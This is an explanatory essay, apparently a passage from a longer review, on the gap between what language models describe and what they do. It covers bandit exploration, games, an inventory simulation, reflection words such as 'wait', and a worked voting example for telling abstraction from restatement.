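| Blue | 2 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 2.12 |
| Green | 4 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The greedy choice is red. UCB chooses blue, because after only two presses blue could easily be better than it looks. The greedy choice is also simpler to compute, since it only requires comparing averages, while UCB combines each average with a count.

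### What Gemma calculated and what it pressed

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, to write down the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, calculate the values and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 presses. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if its calculation gave the highest value to the correct button.

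Gemma's reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time (an appendix gives 89 per cent). But when it was correct, only 21 per cent of Gemma's button presses were the one UCB required, and 58 per cent were the greedy choice (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent).

The result is more specific than the word "greedy" suggests. The study counted a choice as greedy if it had the highest UCB value among the buttons already tried but not the highest overall, which can happen only while at least one button is untried. In all these cases, the model only had to press an untried button, with no need to weigh a bonus against an average, but it pressed one it had already tried.

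In one published response, Gemma stated the UCB rule correctly and gave the untried buttons infinite values. It miscalculated the values of the two tried buttons, blue and green, as 1.17 and 1.47 (the formula gives 1.58 and 1.62), but this didn't matter because both are less than infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green. Gemma described UCB and performed something simpler, but its action matched its stated conclusion. The mistake was in drawing that conclusion from the values, and Gemma never named an untried button as the best choice.

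The 87 per cent may also overstate how well Gemma could do the calculation. While some buttons were untried, it could get the highest value right just by marking theirs as infinite.

Other results in the paper support the view that the difficulty was in trying new buttons. Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as UCB when the researchers made it try every button at the start.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller 2B and 9B versions of Gemma with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. After training, both models came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of available buttons that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points, and an extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised it from 50 to 70 per cent. They conclude that training narrows the knowing–doing gap. But they compared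 reasoning with actions only in the 27B model, which they did not train this way, so their evidence supports only the claim that training improves exploration.

In a further experiment, models trained to copy the choices of a program that follows UCB performed about as well as the program, even when the training examples contained no written reasoning. A model can therefore learn to follow UCB without learning to describe it.

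*PaperGuide* (2026) used a three-button version of the test on a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B. The model identified the best button in 13.7 per cent of steps. When it did, it pressed that button 41.6 per cent of the time. A version trained to read scientific papers scored 16.5 and 50.3 per cent. Random pressing would be right a third of the time, so the original model gained little from correct reasoning. Its larger problem was that it rarely reasoned correctly. Nobody appears to have repeated the Gemma measurement on a leading model of 2026.

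### Two cafés and a walk

A problem from economics gives a less exact test but requires more reasoning. Two cafés in a seaside resort each choose a location and a price, and tourists go wherever the price plus the trouble of walking is lowest. If the trouble of walking rises with the square of the distance, the cafés do better far apart, where they compete less on price, even though it seems sensible to open near the most customers.

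In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) gave problems of this kind to GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. For three questions about hidden facts, such as a rival's costs, GPT-5.2 graded separately whether an answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. Each model gave 27 answers under each of five prompt arrangements.

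With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 8 of 27 answers and applied it correctly in none. Across all five arrangements, it applied the principle correctly in one of 135 answers. GPT-5-mini, with the plain prompt, identified the principle in 10 of 27 answers and applied it correctly in 5.

In one arrangement, the model had to state its principles, then make predictions, and only then decide. GPT-5-mini scored 7 out of 27 on both describing the principle and applying it, and Singh concludes that the gap had fully closed. But it closed partly because correct descriptions fell from 10 to 7, while correct applications rose only from 5 to 7.

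The equal totals also seem to hide mismatches. Singh's table lists a gap of 14.8 per cent for this arrangement, or 4 of 27 answers. That figure is consistent with the rest of the table if it counts answers with the right principle but the wrong application. In that case, only three answers were right on both measures, and four others had the right application without the right principle. A paired test should therefore compare description and performance answer by answer.

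The samples are also smaller than they look, because the 27 answers are repeated attempts at three questions. A model may also know the principle but get the algebra wrong, as may have happened with the game-theory tasks in the potemkin benchmark. The difference between 1 success in 135 and GPT-5-mini's results is large enough to suggest that the two models really differ, but not to show that a prompt can remove the gap.

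### What a character knows

An earlier experiment found a similar gap in how models reason about people. *SimpleToM* (2024) used short stories in which a character doesn't know something that the reader does. In an invented example, the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, and Tom takes the carton to the till. The model answers three questions:

- Is Tom likely to be aware that the milk is sour?
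- Will he pay for it or report it?
- If he pays for it, is that reasonable?

The stories avoid phrases such as "Tom does not notice", which would let a model answer the first question by matching words. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the leading models in the original study scored above 95 per cent on the first kind of question, below 50 per cent on the second and below 25 per cent on the third.

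Guessing would get half of the second and third kinds of question right, so the models were no better than chance at predicting what characters would do and much worse than chance at judging it. They probably judged Tom by what the reader knows, which is simpler than judging him by what he knows.

The character in these stories is unaware of the key fact, so a model could get the same high scores on the first question by answering "no" every time. Adding stories in which the character knows the fact would show whether the models were working out what each character knew. The original study also dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

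### Wrong beliefs and unused ones

A model may choose badly because it misjudged the situation, or because it judged correctly but didn't act on that judgment, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Suppose a player chooses between two actions in a game. Action A earns 10 points if the opponent also plays A, and nothing otherwise. Action B always earns 4. The opponent plays A 70 per cent of the time, so A earns 7 points on average and is the better choice.

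A player who wrongly believes that the opponent plays A only 20 per cent of the time expects 2 points from A and sensibly chooses B. A player who correctly believes that the figure is 70 per cent and still chooses B has failed to use that belief. To distinguish these players, a researcher has to measure the belief separately and work out which action it supports.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B in repeated games with two actions. They asked each model to estimate the opponent's strategy. They also trained a simple formula, called a probe, to read an estimate from the model's internal activity just before it acted. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the ones the model stated.

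Choosing the best action given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. This figure includes very small gains, because a model that gives even a slight probability to the worse action can do better, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. Acting on the probe's estimate would have achieved 96 per cent of the possible improvement over the model's own play.

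A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the probe's estimate may not be the model's belief in the ordinary sense. But the researchers found the same pattern when they used the models' stated estimates instead. A preference for the letter A explained part of the pattern. The models usually chose the best action when it was labeled "A" but did so much less reliably when it was labeled "B", and they still favored "A" after the researchers swapped the labels.

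The prompt required a one-letter answer, so the models could not write out the calculation in it. Newer models also did better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

Written reasoning doesn't always prevent such failures. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), gpt-oss-20b moved through a simple grid, reasoning before each step. In three published examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. These examples don't establish how often this happens.

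### Twenty-six weeks of orders

Real decisions rarely come with a table of payoffs. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a simulation in which a model manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. The model cannot directly observe six conditions, including customer demand and the state of the port and the supplier. Each week it reads noisy reports, explains what it thinks is happening and places an order.

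The researchers compared the model's costs with those of two programs. One doesn't use the reports and orders enough to restore stock to a fixed level. The other receives the same reports as the model, calculates how likely each hidden condition is and chooses the order with the lowest expected cost. The skill score is 0 for a model whose costs match the first program's and 1 for one whose costs match the second's. In one game, the first program's costs were $9,101, the second's were $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5's were $8,539, so Claude scored (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26.

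| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Games cheaper than the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week they began. Grok and DeepSeek named them slightly sooner than the other two, yet on average they did worse than a program that ignored the reports. So the differences in skill must come mostly from what the models did after noticing a problem. Each model played each game only once, but the differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

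The models made the mistake of ordering too little as well as too much. In one game, Claude recognised that the port was congested but counted 104 units in transit as available stock, although many were stuck there. It stopped ordering by sea and had no stock for four weeks. In another, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure, which lasted two weeks. It paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week.

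Deb and Krishnan describe these as failures to act on correct beliefs, but knowing that a port is congested is different from knowing what to order. Claude's order followed from its written reasoning, which contained a mistake about the stock in transit, so it did not state the best order and then place a different one. The second program also had a planning advantage because it had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a general description.

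Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving a model the correct diagnosis in a new query and asking which of several orders would cost least. If it chose the right order there but a worse one in the game, it would have failed to use an ability it had. If it chose badly both times, it could recognise the problem but not identify the order that would fix it.

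## Words of reflection in reasoning transcripts

A model that has counted delayed goods as available stock could catch the mistake by checking its reasoning before it places an order. Reasoning models often write phrases that suggest they are doing this, such as "wait" and "let me check". But the presence or absence of these phrases doesn't establish whether a model has checked a step.

### Counting the word

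Researchers usually find reflection in a transcript by searching for phrases that signal it. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) split each transcript at its blank lines and counted a part as reflection if it contained a phrase like "Wait" or "Let me check". One model they tested had 8 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek had trained it on R1's outputs. Reflection took up 23 per cent of this model's reasoning tokens on school arithmetic and 36 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems.

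Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, searched for 17 terms, including "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" and "think again". "Wait" made up about 97 per cent of the reflections they detected. They attribute this figure to DeepSeek-R1, but they describe testing a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters. The figure also depends on their list, which leaves out "hmm" and "let me double-check".

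A search for words can't tell whether the model checked a step or changed its answer. The lines in this table are invented.

| The model has written | It continues | Word | Check | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 92 | "Wait, 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so it's 102." | yes | yes | yes |
| 17 × 6 = 92 | "Wait, so the answer is 92." | yes | no | no |
| 17 × 6 = 102 | "Wait, 102 ÷ 6 is 17, so that's right." | yes | yes | no |
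| 17 × 6 = 102 | "102 ÷ 6 is 17, so that's right." | no | yes | no |

A keyword count treats the first three lines alike and misses the fourth.

Real transcripts mix these cases. In one from Zhu and colleagues, a model had to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, which give a point's distance from the origin and its angle. The usual formula for the angle required dividing 3 by 0. The model wrote "Wait, division by zero?" and worked out the angle from the point's position on the vertical axis instead. It then wrote "wait" twice more, each time to confirm an answer that was already right.

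### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested whether reasoning models need words of reflection. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers lowered the scores of 17 words so far that the model would almost never choose them. These included "wait", "hmm" and "verify", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any".

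The table gives results for three reasoning models on American mathematics competitions, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Competition | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3% → 95.5% | 7,542 → 5,267 |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0% → 96.0% | 6,366 → 4,524 |
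| | AIME 2024 | 70.0% → 69.3% | 15,161 → 11,185 |
| | AIME 2025 | 59.3% → 62.7% | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 6,424 → 5,560 |
| | AIME 2024 | 81.3% → 83.3% | 12,720 → 10,732 |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.7% → 64.4% | 14,987 → 12,930 |

Transcript length fell in every comparison, by 13 to 31 per cent. (The paper's headline range of 27 to 51 per cent includes problems with images and video.) Accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

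The models did need to reason in writing. When a prompt made them skip this step, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 40 per cent for QwQ-32B and 20 per cent for Qwen3-32B, although a tighter length limit may have caused some of the loss.

The ban also didn't stop the models from checking their work. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid solution and tested the remaining one in both original equations without using the banned words. When the words were allowed, it went through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore shows that these models could do without the words, but it doesn't settle whether they needed to check their work.

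Scores fell much more for distilled models. The smaller Qwen3 models, which learned from the outputs of larger ones, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend on the banned words to structure their reasoning. The loss may also come from banning "but" and "now", which a model uses for much more than reflection.

### Reflections that only agree

A narrower intervention would remove only the reflections that add nothing. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflections that affirm what the model has already written, often after a correct step. Models tended to give the first word of these reflections a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so they could almost as easily have continued with the solution.

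The researchers used this difference to decide which reflections to block. They prevented a model from writing "wait" whenever it gave the word a probability below a set threshold. The table gives averages over four sets of mathematics problems. The first two columns of results use the thresholds Liu and colleagues chose for their main results, 0.7 for some models and 0.9 for others.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens, before → after | Reduction in length with a threshold of 0.3 |
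|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 64.9% → 64.2% | 8,238 → 6,694 | 6.5% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 81.3% → 82.0% | 6,418 → 5,497 | 4.7% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 88.2% → 88.2% | 5,332 → 4,736 | 0.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% → 92.1% | 6,804 → 6,187 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.5% → 91.9% | 6,684 → 6,126 | 2.7% |

Transcripts became 8 to 19 per cent shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. However, Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests that only thresholds up to 0.3 remove affirming reflections while keeping most others, and at 0.3 the reduction in length was small. A threshold of 0.9 blocks "wait" unless the model assigns it a probability of at least 90 per cent, so it must block many other reflections too. At that threshold, all five models lost accuracy, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The researchers attribute such losses to the removal of necessary reflections, though chance could explain some of them.

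### Where "wait" comes from

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with reinforcement learning, the model came to use "wait" and similar words several times more often. This led to reports of an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its steps. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) counted "wait" at successive stages in the training of open models to examine whether reinforcement learning produces the word.

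They found 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that didn't use the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. In 17 of the 18 cases, "wait" remained below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent correct and wrote the word four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. (Its first score was low partly because of the prompt format.)

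Models usually picked up the word from training text. Fourteen models did not use it before their developers trained them on reasoning transcripts, and 13 of them began to use it afterward. In the open model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a middle stage of training, when the developers added such transcripts. These comparisons identify the stage of training at which the word appeared, but not the particular texts it came from.

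Reinforcement learning can make a model that already writes "wait" use the word more often or stop using it. OLMo-3's developers used a method that raised the word's frequency from about 5 to 13 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues trained a small model to write "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, then applied their own method of reinforcement learning. The model stopped writing the word, while its accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. Changes in how often a model writes "wait" are therefore poor evidence of whether it has learned to reflect or stopped reflecting.

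Models mostly copy the word "wait", but it can still carry information. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded how often the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 | After an error (hits) | After correct steps (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
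| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The researchers measured how well the word separates errors from correct steps with a formula from the study of perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A word that appeared equally often after errors and correct steps would have a d′ of 0. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 during training, so the word became a better sign of an error, even though the model also wrote it more often after correct steps.

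Most occurrences of "wait" may still follow correct steps, because correct steps are more common. If one step in ten contained an error and these rates applied, 7.4 per cent of all steps would be errors followed by "wait" and 22.9 per cent would be correct steps followed by it, so only about a quarter of the occurrences would follow an error. The test also doesn't measure whether the model then found and corrected the error.

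### When reflection helps

Other experiments suggest that some reflection does improve answers. Yan and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's internal states at the start of reflective steps and at the start of other steps. By subtracting this difference from the model's states, they could make it reflect less on the same problems.

With the strongest suppression, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model used 32 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 86.0 to 82.1 per cent. QwQ-32B used 21 per cent fewer tokens and lost only 0.3 points. Reflection evidently mattered more for the smaller model's accuracy. These figures are averages over ten runs.

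Yan and colleagues found that answers with more reflection were wrong more often, but as in the legal study, hard problems could explain both the reflection and the errors. In the distilled model, reflection also tended to follow steps where the model was less certain of its next token, which is roughly when a person would want to check.

Zhu and colleagues found that changing a model's internal states to encourage reflection can work better than adding the word "wait" to its answers. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 44.0 per cent of MATH-500. When the researchers added "wait" to the end of short answers so that the model would continue, accuracy fell to 40.1 per cent. When they shifted the model's internal states towards those that precede reflection, accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent. The answers with the added word were longer on average, so length alone doesn't explain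 the improvement. But shifting the internal states may have changed more than the amount of reflection.

Kou and colleagues provide a little direct evidence about revision. A panel of experts labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 without knowing which stage of training each came from. From these labels, the researchers estimated that the share of sentences revising earlier reasoning rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent during reinforcement learning. One LLM judge's labels showed a fall instead, from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, because it overcounted revisions at the start.

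Removing reflection could also leave average accuracy unchanged even if reflection affects individual answers. For example, in every hundred answers, it might correct four wrong ones and make four correct ones wrong. A more informative test would compare the first and last answers in each transcript and count how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The models that Panda and colleagues tested almost never corrected a first answer, but they were following fixed steps instead of looking for a solution.

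### Coding operations instead of words

Looking for operations instead of keywords avoids some of these problems. Suppose a child's LEGO wing collapses, and the child tries a shorter one and then decides to build a plane the same way. The child has backtracked and generalised without using any special word. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, use a similar example to introduce 28 elements of reasoning, which they drew from cognitive science and divided into four groups:

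- properties that sound reasoning maintains, such as logical coherence;
- controls, such as choosing a strategy or evaluating progress;
- ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by rank;
- operations, such as verification, backtracking and abstraction.

GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed each element in 192,709 transcripts. The researchers count 18 models, but one is a collection of image-related transcripts that other models had helped to polish. Most of the data came from 16 open-weight models, which each answered 10,612 text questions. The study excluded commercial models such as Gemini because they provide only summaries of their reasoning. GPT-4.1's annotations describe what a transcript contains, which may not match the computation inside the model.

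To find out which elements go with success, the researchers used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information. If b is an element and s is a successful answer, the measure is

NPMI = ln[P(b, s) / (P(b) P(s))] / −ln P(b, s)

where P(b, s) is the probability that both occur together. It is 0 when the element and success are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. For example, suppose an element appears in 20 per cent of transcripts and half of all transcripts succeed. By chance, 10 per cent would have both. If 15 per cent do, the NPMI is about 0.21.

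The researchers also recorded which elements followed, contained or accompanied others. They could then compare the sequence models used most often on a type of problem with the sequence most closely associated with success.

The two differed most on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas and diagnoses. In successful transcripts, the models organised the problem in more varied ways and monitored their progress more. But as problems became less clearly defined, the models narrowed their approach, mostly working forward one step at a time. In successful diagnoses, they typically chose an approach first, then considered which concepts were relevant, and then traced causes.

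Success is a weak measure on these problems. GPT-4o judged the answers, and when a question had no correct answer, it compared them with an answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Success rates on dilemmas ranged from about 3 per cent for one model to 99 per cent for another. An element may therefore be associated with success partly because the models GPT-4o preferred use it often.

Kargupta and colleagues also recorded 18 people thinking aloud as they solved some of the same problems, producing 54 transcripts. People used more abstraction and reasoned more about concepts, while models tended to list surface details. The researchers offer these recordings as illustrations, not as a measure of human ability. People may skip routine steps when they speak, which would make abstract remarks a larger share of what they say.

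### Ability and habit

In a further experiment, Kargupta and colleagues put the successful structures into prompts. For a diagnosis, they told the model to choose an approach, then identify the relevant concepts, then look for causes. The prompts improved performance on open-ended problems, by 66.7 per cent at most, and left performance on well-defined problems about the same.

The researchers conclude that models have abilities they do not use spontaneously. If a short prompt improves a model's reasoning, the model could already carry out the steps, and its usual approach was partly habit. Zhu and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since Llama solved more problems without further training.

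But the prompt also supplies some of the reasoning. Suppose a boiler keeps losing pressure, and a model responds with a list of ten possible faults. If a prompt tells it to consider first where the water could be going, and then what could cause each kind of loss, the prompt's writer has already chosen a structure for the problem, and the model only has to fill it in. Choosing a suitable structure is a large part of higher-order reasoning.

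The result is therefore good evidence that models can follow a useful structure, but weaker evidence that they can choose one. To test the choice separately, researchers could describe several structures, ask the model which would suit a new kind of problem, and then ask it to solve the problem without further guidance. This would distinguish a model that chooses well but returns to its usual list out of habit from one that needs the prompt to specify a suitable structure.

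### Building chains of named inferences

A model could also show that it recognises forms of reasoning by labelling the steps of a real argument. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHE*, tested this with three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. Steel expands in heat, and these rails are steel, so they will expand in heat.
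- **Induction** draws a rule from cases. Steel rails in several cities have lengthened on hot days, so steel expands in heat.
- **Abduction** proposes an explanation. These rails have buckled, and heat can buckle rails, so they probably got hot.

The researchers took the introductions of 70 scientific papers published in 2025 and the abstracts of the works they cited. A model had to reconstruct the argument for each paper's main idea as a tree of steps. Every step needed a matching pair of premises, such as a rule and a case for deduction, and the model could add premises the paper left unstated. If a program found errors in the tree's structure, the model had one chance to repair them.

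A step counted as correct if at least two of three LLM judges agreed that its conclusion followed by the named kind of inference. Steps with invalid labels counted as wrong. The ten models, all from 2024 or 2025, averaged 28.3 per cent. The table shows five of them.

| Model | All steps | Valid labels: abduction | Valid labels: deduction | Valid labels: induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 41.4% | 72.5% | 56.9% | 55.5% |
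| OpenAI o3 | 35.6% | 57.4% | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Grok 3 | 33.1% | 87.1% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.1% | 48.8% | 40.6% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 56.9% | 63.4% | 59.3% |

Invalid labels account for much of the failure. GPT-4o was right in about 60 per cent of its validly labelled steps but only 16 per cent of all its steps, which implies that roughly three quarters of its steps had invalid labels. Some of these errors are serious, such as pairing a case from a deduction with background knowledge from an abduction, which describes none of the three inferences. Others may be clerical, such as inventing the label "deduction-knowledge" for a premise that does state a rule.

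The scores don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack a genuine grasp of reasoning. Reconstructing someone else's argument in strict notation is a different task from reasoning well, and a good scientist might also find it difficult. The judging could also have favoured some models. The three judges agreed with human annotators more than 88 per cent of the time, but all three were versions of models in the test. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose two versions came first and second.

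ARCHE doesn't test whether models can define the three types of inference, so it can't show a gap between describing and performing them. It also reports no human scores to compare with the models' scores. Researchers could make both comparisons by asking the same models for definitions and asking scientists to reconstruct the arguments of papers in their own fields.

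## How a reader can tell abstraction from restatement

Like ARCHE, several of the earlier experiments tested only describing or only performing, and most had results that could be explained another way. These gaps matter because a score can overstate or understate a model's ability. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a revised version of their study of visual puzzles, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) argue that scores overstated models' grasp of the rules when the puzzles were presented as text and understated it when they were presented as images.

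| Experiment | What the model described | What it performed | Who or what scored it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Definitions of concepts | Recognising, writing and editing instances | Researchers, experts and a program | Some tasks also needed algebra or personal judgement, and no people took them |
| *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* | Moral reasons | The choice in the same answer | LLM judges | Training and scoring may reward the same language |
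| *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* | Ways of making sense of a situation | Nothing separate | One LLM judge | Newer models may only write fuller answers |
| Beger and colleagues | The rule behind a puzzle | The output grid | People for rules, exact match for grids | People saw images, while models did best with digits |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing (the prompt gave the rules) | Comparing legal cases at three levels | A program | Small errors multiply at the top level |
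| Reid and Vempala | An algorithm, in code or in words | Worked cases and counterexamples | Researchers, at least in part | Working through a long case invites slips |
| Zhang | Methods of arithmetic | The arithmetic | Comparison with exact answers | The prompt left a long final sum as one step |
| Panda and colleagues | Nothing (the prompt gave the steps) | Procedures of 5 to 95 steps | A program | Formatting, and possible errors in the answer key |
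| Schmied and colleagues | A rule for choosing buttons | The button pressed | Comparison with the rule's own choice | The model may only avoid untried buttons |
| Wang and colleagues | Reflection, in words such as "wait" | Competition mathematics | Comparison with exact answers | Models can check their work without the words |

The tasks with exact scoring stayed within one system of rules, such as one body of law or one algorithm. The two experiments on the highest stages of reasoning relied on LLM judges, and vocabulary and formatting can sway their scores. To tell whether an answer really compares whole systems, a reader needs a comparison whose result anyone can check, such as one between voting rules.

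### Two answers about voting

In this constructed example, five people choose among options A, B and C. Three rank them A > B > C, and two rank them B > C > A. Majority rule here compares the options two at a time and prefers whichever one more voters rank higher. The Borda count gives 2 points to each voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last.

A prompt supplies these ballots and asks for a metasystematic comparison of the two systems. One model might answer like this:

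> From a metasystematic perspective, majority rule and the Borda count are two coherent frameworks for collective choice. Majority rule follows the preference of the greater number, while the Borda count uses each voter's full ranking. Neither is simply right. Holding them in dialectical tension lets us see what each one misses, and a mature society can live with that paradox.

Another might answer like this:

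> The systems differ in whether a third option can affect the choice between two others. A beats B by 3 votes to 2 under majority rule, wherever the voters place C. But B beats A by 7 points to 6 under the Borda count, because two voters place C between B and A, which doubles B's lead on those ballots. If C withdraws, A beats B under both systems, by 3 points to 2 in the Borda count.

The table confirms the second answer's figures. Without C, a first choice is worth 1 point and a second choice 0.

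| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, A against B | 3 | 2 | – |
| Borda points with C | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Borda points without C | 3 | 2 | – |

The second answer takes one property, checks both systems against it and predicts a result that the prompt did not give. The comparison is incomplete, because with other ballots the verdicts of majority rule can form a circle, as the diner's preferences did in the four-story problem, while points always produce an order, apart from ties.

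### Five checks

The quickest check is to delete the words that come from theories of development and see what claim is left. In the first answer, those words are "metasystematic", "frameworks", "dialectical tension" and "paradox". Without them, the only claim left is that majority rule follows the larger number and the Borda count uses whole rankings, which restates how the two systems work. The second answer contains no such words, so the check leaves its claim unchanged.

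Deleting words doesn't catch restatement in plain language. It can also make a meaningful technical term look empty. An economist might write that the Borda count violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This means that a third option can change how the count ranks two others. Deleting the technical phrase would leave the sentence without a claim, although the full sentence makes the same point as the second answer. The reader should therefore replace a technical term with its definition before deciding that it is empty.

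A word that adds nothing for the reader may still help the model that writes it, as the ban on "wait" and similar words suggested for some distilled models. The evidence is mixed, though. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters performed almost as well after researchers penalised words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", and that its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. Deleting words from a finished answer can therefore test what the answer claims, but not how the model arrived at it.

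A reader can also ask what would make the answer false. No set of ballots could contradict the statement that each system "illuminates what the other leaves in shadow". The second answer would be false if B still had more points than A after C withdrew, or if moving C up or down the ballots changed which of A and B the majority preferred.

Testability alone doesn't rule out false or trivial claims. "Both systems choose A" is easy to test but false, so the reader has to carry out the test as well as imagine it. "B has 7 points" is testable and true but trivial, because the claim that matters is about how the systems differ.

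The third check is to change one premise. Suppose the two voters in the minority rank B > A > C instead of B > C > A. A now has 8 Borda points, B has 7 and C has none, so A wins under both systems, and C's withdrawal changes neither result. The first answer could stay the same word for word. A reader could predict the change from the reason given in the second answer, because no voter now ranks C between B and A.

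A model could get the changed case right just by counting again, without identifying any general property. It would then have used both systems correctly but compared only their results. It can help to ask which changes to the ballots could alter the Borda count's result for A and B but never the majority result, since one recount can't answer that.

In the fourth check, the reader gives the model a new case with the same structure but unfamiliar names, which should not change the answer. For example, seven judges rank three cheeses called Tarn, Velt and Osk. Four rank them Tarn > Velt > Osk, and three rank them Velt > Osk > Tarn. Tarn wins by majority, but Velt wins the Borda count by 10 to 8. If Osk is disqualified, Tarn wins on both. The reason in the second answer applies directly to this case, while nothing in the first answer helps with it. That reason also gives a general condition.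 If m voters rank the options A > B > C and n rank them B > C > A, A beats B by majority when m > n, but beats B on the Borda count only when m > 2n. The two systems therefore disagree when n < m < 2n.

A model may recognise the old pattern under the new names and predict a reversal without working through the votes. Textbooks discuss this weakness of the Borda count, so the pattern is probably in the training data. Some of the new cases should therefore have no reversal, such as one with five voters in the first group and two in the second. A model can also fail because the names or symbols are hard for it to read, as may have happened when researchers replaced the digits in visual puzzles with punctuation.

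Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a formal version of the third and fourth checks. If a change t preserves the logic of a text x, the model's probabilities for the next token should hardly move:

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here κ(· | x) denotes the model's probabilities after x, and V is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The smaller ε is, the less the model responds to changes that shouldn't matter. A second condition is that if y follows from x by a rule of logic, κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. A reader can test this by changing a premise and checking whether the model gives the new conclusion a probability this high.

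Suppose a model names the correct Borda winner with probability 0.9 in the original case and 0.7 in the renamed one, and otherwise always names the same rival. The distance is then 0.2. The tester has to translate the names back before comparing, because the formula would otherwise treat "B" and "Velt" as different outputs even when both are right.

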